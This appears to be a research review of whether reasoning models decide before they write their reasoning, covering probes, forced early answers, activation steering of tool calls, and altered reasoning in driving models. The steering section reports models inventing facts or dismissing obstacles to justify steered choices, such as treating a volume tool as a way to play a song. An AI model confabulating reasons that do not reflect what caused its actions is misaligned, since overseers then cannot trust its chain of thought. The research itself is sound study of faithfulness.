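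This result is limited to 196 short conversations. In full-length ones, the probes found a modest early signal beyond what the words revealed. The jump at the end is also weaker evidence than it looks, because by then the model may have written that it should stay silent, and the probe could be detecting that sentence.

### Forcing an answer partway through

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and made it answer immediately. Each forced answer shows what the model would have answered if it had stopped reasoning at that point. The answers form a series A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ, where A₀ is the answer without any reasoning and Aₙ is the answer after all of it.

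For Qwen3-4B, the forced answer changed in only 32% of queries. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens (words or parts of words) on average. But these averages cover four very different tasks. The breakdown below excludes changes that lasted only a sentence or two.

| Task | Queries in which the answer changed | Tokens after the last change |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 1% | 856 |
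| Multiple-choice questions | 33% | 867 |
| Writing a search query | 37% | 107 |
| Problems with a numerical answer | 77% | 1,193 |

"Decide early and explain later" accurately describes how the model chose tools, but not how it solved numerical problems. When Datta and colleagues cut off all the reasoning, accuracy fell by 60 percentage points on the numerical problems and by about 15 on the multiple-choice questions.

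Much of the later reasoning text still seems unnecessary. Researchers trained a probe to detect when the model's answer would no longer change, and stopped it at that point. This saved about 500 tokens per query and reduced accuracy by about two percentage points.

Ri and colleagues made a simpler comparison for refusals, collecting 32 responses to each request with reasoning and 32 without, and recording whether most of each set were refusals. The result was the same with and without reasoning for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and the type of request. Where the result changed, reasoning made three models more likely to comply with harmful and harmless requests alike and a fourth more likely to refuse both, so no model handled both kinds better.

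They also cut the reasoning off a fifth of the way through and collected eight final responses from each beginning. If q is the share of the eight that are refusals, 4q(1 − q) measures how much the responses vary, from 0 when all or none are refusals to 1 when half are. The average was below 0.2, which is about the value expected if each beginning led to the same outcome 95% of the time. On its own, this doesn't show that the model decided before it reasoned, since it might have decided during the first fifth.

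Reasoning had a much larger effect on when Qwen3-8B spoke up. With reasoning, the model spoke at 23% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, down from 99% without it. But it also missed 58% of the moments when it should have spoken, up from 3%.

That result complicates experiments that interrupt reasoning, because an interruption may simply push a model back towards what it does without reasoning. Mendi and Bent checked for this by replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler of the same length. The filler changed more decisions than cutting the reasoning short did. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning had a modest but reliable effect, bringing decisions back towards those the model made with all of it, so the content of the reasoning mattered. It mattered even though the probes couldn't yet detect a decision at the halfway point, perhaps because the first half supplied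 considerations but no conclusion.

Interruptions of this kind would tend to make forced answers differ from final ones, so they can't explain why the choice of tool hardly ever changed.

### Steering the choice and watching the text

To find out whether the early activity causes the choice, Esakkiraja and colleagues steered the models. They averaged the activity before tool calls (μ₊) and before other responses (μ₋), and added a multiple of the difference to the activity h:

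h′ = h + α(μ₊ − μ₋)

A positive α pushes the model towards calling a tool, and a negative one pushes it away. They tested each direction on 100 requests where the model had originally done the opposite. These are the shares of choices that changed at the strongest setting:

| Model and requests | Pushed away from a tool call | Pushed towards a tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B on When2Call, with reasoning | 49% | 62% |
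| Qwen3-4B on When2Call, without reasoning | 18% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B on BFCL, with reasoning | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B on BFCL, without reasoning | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B on When2Call, with reasoning | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL, with reasoning | 58% | 79% |

(A separate breakdown gives 45% instead of 49% for the first figure.) A control direction, taken from an unrelated task about true and false statements, changed none of the choices, so the effect was specific to the tool-call direction.

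When steering changed a model's choice, the text it wrote often justified the new choice. In one example, a user asks to hear the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explains that it can't play music. When steered towards a tool call, it treated the volume tool as a way to play the song and set the volume to 100.

Two other language models compared the original and steered responses and sorted the changes into categories. Where they agreed, in 156 of the 161 responses that had switched to a tool call, the model either invented facts to support the call or dismissed an obvious obstacle. It did either of these in only 4 of the 88 responses that had switched away from a tool call. More often in those, it wavered, repeated itself or simply argued for the new choice. This may be because a model has to make an excuse for an unsuitable tool call but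 can justify not calling a tool just by raising a doubt. One model, for instance, justified not searching for a hair salon by saying that the user had named the city but not the state.

These justifications resemble those of people who defended a photograph they hadn't chosen, and because of them we can't safely treat a fluent chain of thought as a record of what caused a choice. But the experiment doesn't show that the reasoning had no effect on the choice. The researchers took the direction from activity before the reasoning, but they kept adding it while the model wrote. The steering could have changed the reasoning, which then changed the choice. That would explain why Qwen3-4B's choices changed more often with reasoning than without it. To test the early activity alone, the researchers would have to stop steering before the first word of reasoning.

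### Changing the text itself

A more direct way to test whether an action depends on the written reasoning is to replace that reasoning. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this with driving models that take in camera images and write their reasoning before acting. When they inserted reasoning that didn't match the scene, the score for choosing the correct direction fell from 72 to 12 out of 100. When they kept the model's own reasoning but randomly swapped words such as "left" and "right", the score fell to 17.

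Planning an exact path was different. The average error rose only from 1.83 metres to 2.00 with the mismatched reasoning and to 1.88 with the reversed words. The same contrast appears in a measure of how much the reasoning r supports the correct decision d:

c = log p(d | image, prompt, r) − log p(d | image, prompt, blanks)

On average, c was 1.81 for directions, which means the reasoning made the correct direction about six times as probable as blanks did. For paths, c was 0.09. A sentence can give a direction such as "turn left", but it is a poor way to specify a curve to within a few centimetres, so the model probably took the path mostly from the image.

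These results show that the text can control an action, but not that the model's own text usually leads it to an action it wouldn't otherwise have taken. In the same way, a traveler who always follows her written directions will go wrong if someone alters them, even if she knew the way before she wrote them down.

Lin and colleagues also trained models to act first and explain afterwards, an arrangement they call decide-then-explain. In this arrangement, the explanation can't influence the action.

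| | No reasoning | Reasoning, then action | Action, then explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving direction (score out of 100) | 73.5 | 72.1 | 74.5 |
| Robot tasks completed | 62.0% | 67.1% | 69.2% |

Acting before explaining worked best in both cases. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order, because the models were also trained differently. But two general video models, with no change in training, also answered questions 1 to 4 percentage points more accurately when they gave the answer before the explanation. The models trained to explain afterwards did better than models trained without explanations, so learning to write the explanations seems to have improved the actions that came before them.

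The reasoning text seems to have less influence on refusal decisions. Ri and colleagues looked for places where the reasoning swung between favouring refusal and favouring compliance, and collected 100 final responses from just before each swing and 100 from just after. Between 71% and 92% of swings had no statistically significant effect on the outcome. About three-quarters happened when at least 95% of responses already went one way. In some of those cases, the text may only have come to reflect a decision the model was already going to make. The swings with a significant effect nearly always moved the outcome in the direction the text implied.

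### Why the results differ

The choice of model can't explain all of the disagreement. Qwen3-8B was one of the models whose refusals were predictable at the first word, and it was also the model that didn't decide when to speak until late in its reasoning.

The task matters more. It is obvious from the request whether a weather program can answer a question about the weather, while a numerical problem may require several steps that depend on one another. Ri and colleagues report that two other 2026 studies, by Boppana and colleagues and by Cox and colleagues, found that answers are much harder to read early when the questions are harder.

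Difficulty isn't the whole explanation, though. Datta and colleagues also used three harder tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the model got only 5% right, and the forced answer stayed the same in 49% of questions. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the model got 73% right, and the forced answer stayed the same in 27% of problems. Many of the unchanged answers on Humanity's Last Exam must have been wrong guesses that reasoning couldn't improve. Answers seem to change most when the model can't solve a problem at once but can solve it by working through the steps. The tests also differ in format, so this is only suggestive.

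Training can also move a decision earlier. Mendi and Bent trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to say whether to speak without reasoning first. A probe could then read the decision from the model's internal activity before the model answered, with an AUROC of 0.997. Developers train models extensively on when to refuse and when to call tools, so those decisions may have become direct responses in the same way. The results from the driving models would also fit this explanation. Reasoning raised the score of a model early in training from 64 to 69, but slightly lowered the scores of models with more driving training.

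Some early predictions may have little to do with decisions. If flat A costs more than a renter can pay, a friend can predict that she will take flat B before she has thought about it. A probe can likewise succeed by detecting something in the request that makes the outcome likely. Mendi and Bent's early probe would have looked modestly successful if they hadn't compared it with a classifier given only the words. They also found that mixing examples from different sources makes early probes look better, because a probe can learn to tell the sources apart. Esakkiraja and colleagues used several request sets, one of which combines a collection where no tool fits the request with another where a tool plainly does. They didn't include a text-only comparison, so it is unclear how much of the high AUROC reflects a choice the model has already made.

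Forced answers don't have this weakness, because they show what the model does when it stops. Tool choices almost never changed under forced answering, which is therefore better evidence that the model decides early than the probe results are.

### What an early decision would show

If a model settles on an answer before it writes any reasons, that would be evidence against explicit weighing as the source of the answer, but not against implicit weighing. The forward pass that processes the request might combine several considerations, such as how dangerous the requested information is and how likely the user is to have a good reason for wanting it. Ri and colleagues found that refusals are hard to predict from the model's activity during most of the request and become much easier to predict near its end. This would happen if the model combined information from the whole request, but also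 if one alarming phrase determined the answer and the model stored the result at the end. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by testing whether the model consistently trades off danger against likely purpose.

Reasoning can also be useful after a model has begun to lean toward an answer, just as the early brain signal in Libet's experiments doesn't rule out later influences on the action. An answer may stay the same because the model checked it and found nothing wrong. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right at first. If reasoning corrects 15 of the 30 wrong answers and changes nothing else, 85% of the answers stay the same, yet accuracy rises from 70% to 85%. Nobody could know in advance which answers needed correcting, so the reasoning about the other 85 wasn't necessarily wasted.

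Whether a model really checks its answer depends on what it would do if the answer were wrong. In the steering experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote 477 tokens of reasoning on average when it kept to its tool call on When2Call despite being steered away from it, compared with 208 without steering. This could mean that the model reconsidered and returned to its original choice. But when it resisted being steered towards a tool call, it wrote no more than usual. A better test would be to plant a wrong first answer in the reasoning and see how often the model corrects it.

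The dip in predictability early in the reasoning is similarly ambiguous. The model might briefly reconsider its decision, or its activity might mostly represent the sentence it is writing, which would make an unchanged decision harder to detect.

### Larger models

Most of these experiments used models with between 2 billion and 30 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Larger models might decide earlier because they can do more in a single pass, or they might make better use of long reasoning.

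The evidence on size is mixed. Datta and colleagues found no consistent trend with size. On numerical problems, the forced answer never changed in 24% of queries for Qwen3-4B and 38% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest model they tested. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the figure was only 15% at its highest reasoning setting. Claude 3.5 Haiku planned its rhyme while the much smaller Gemma improvised, but the two also differ in design and training, and neither wrote any reasoning before the couplet.

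Mendi and Bent also gave their conversation task to two of OpenAI's commercial models. Asking GPT-4o to reason first made little difference, and it still missed 94% of the moments when it should have spoken. GPT-5.1 spoke much more often when asked to reason, and it wrongly spoke up at 73% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, compared with 47% otherwise. Reasoning clearly changed what GPT-5.1 did, but not for the better, and we can't tell from the change when it made each decision. Researchers would have to make it answer partway through its reasoning or read its internal activity, and only OpenAI can read the internal activity of its closed models.
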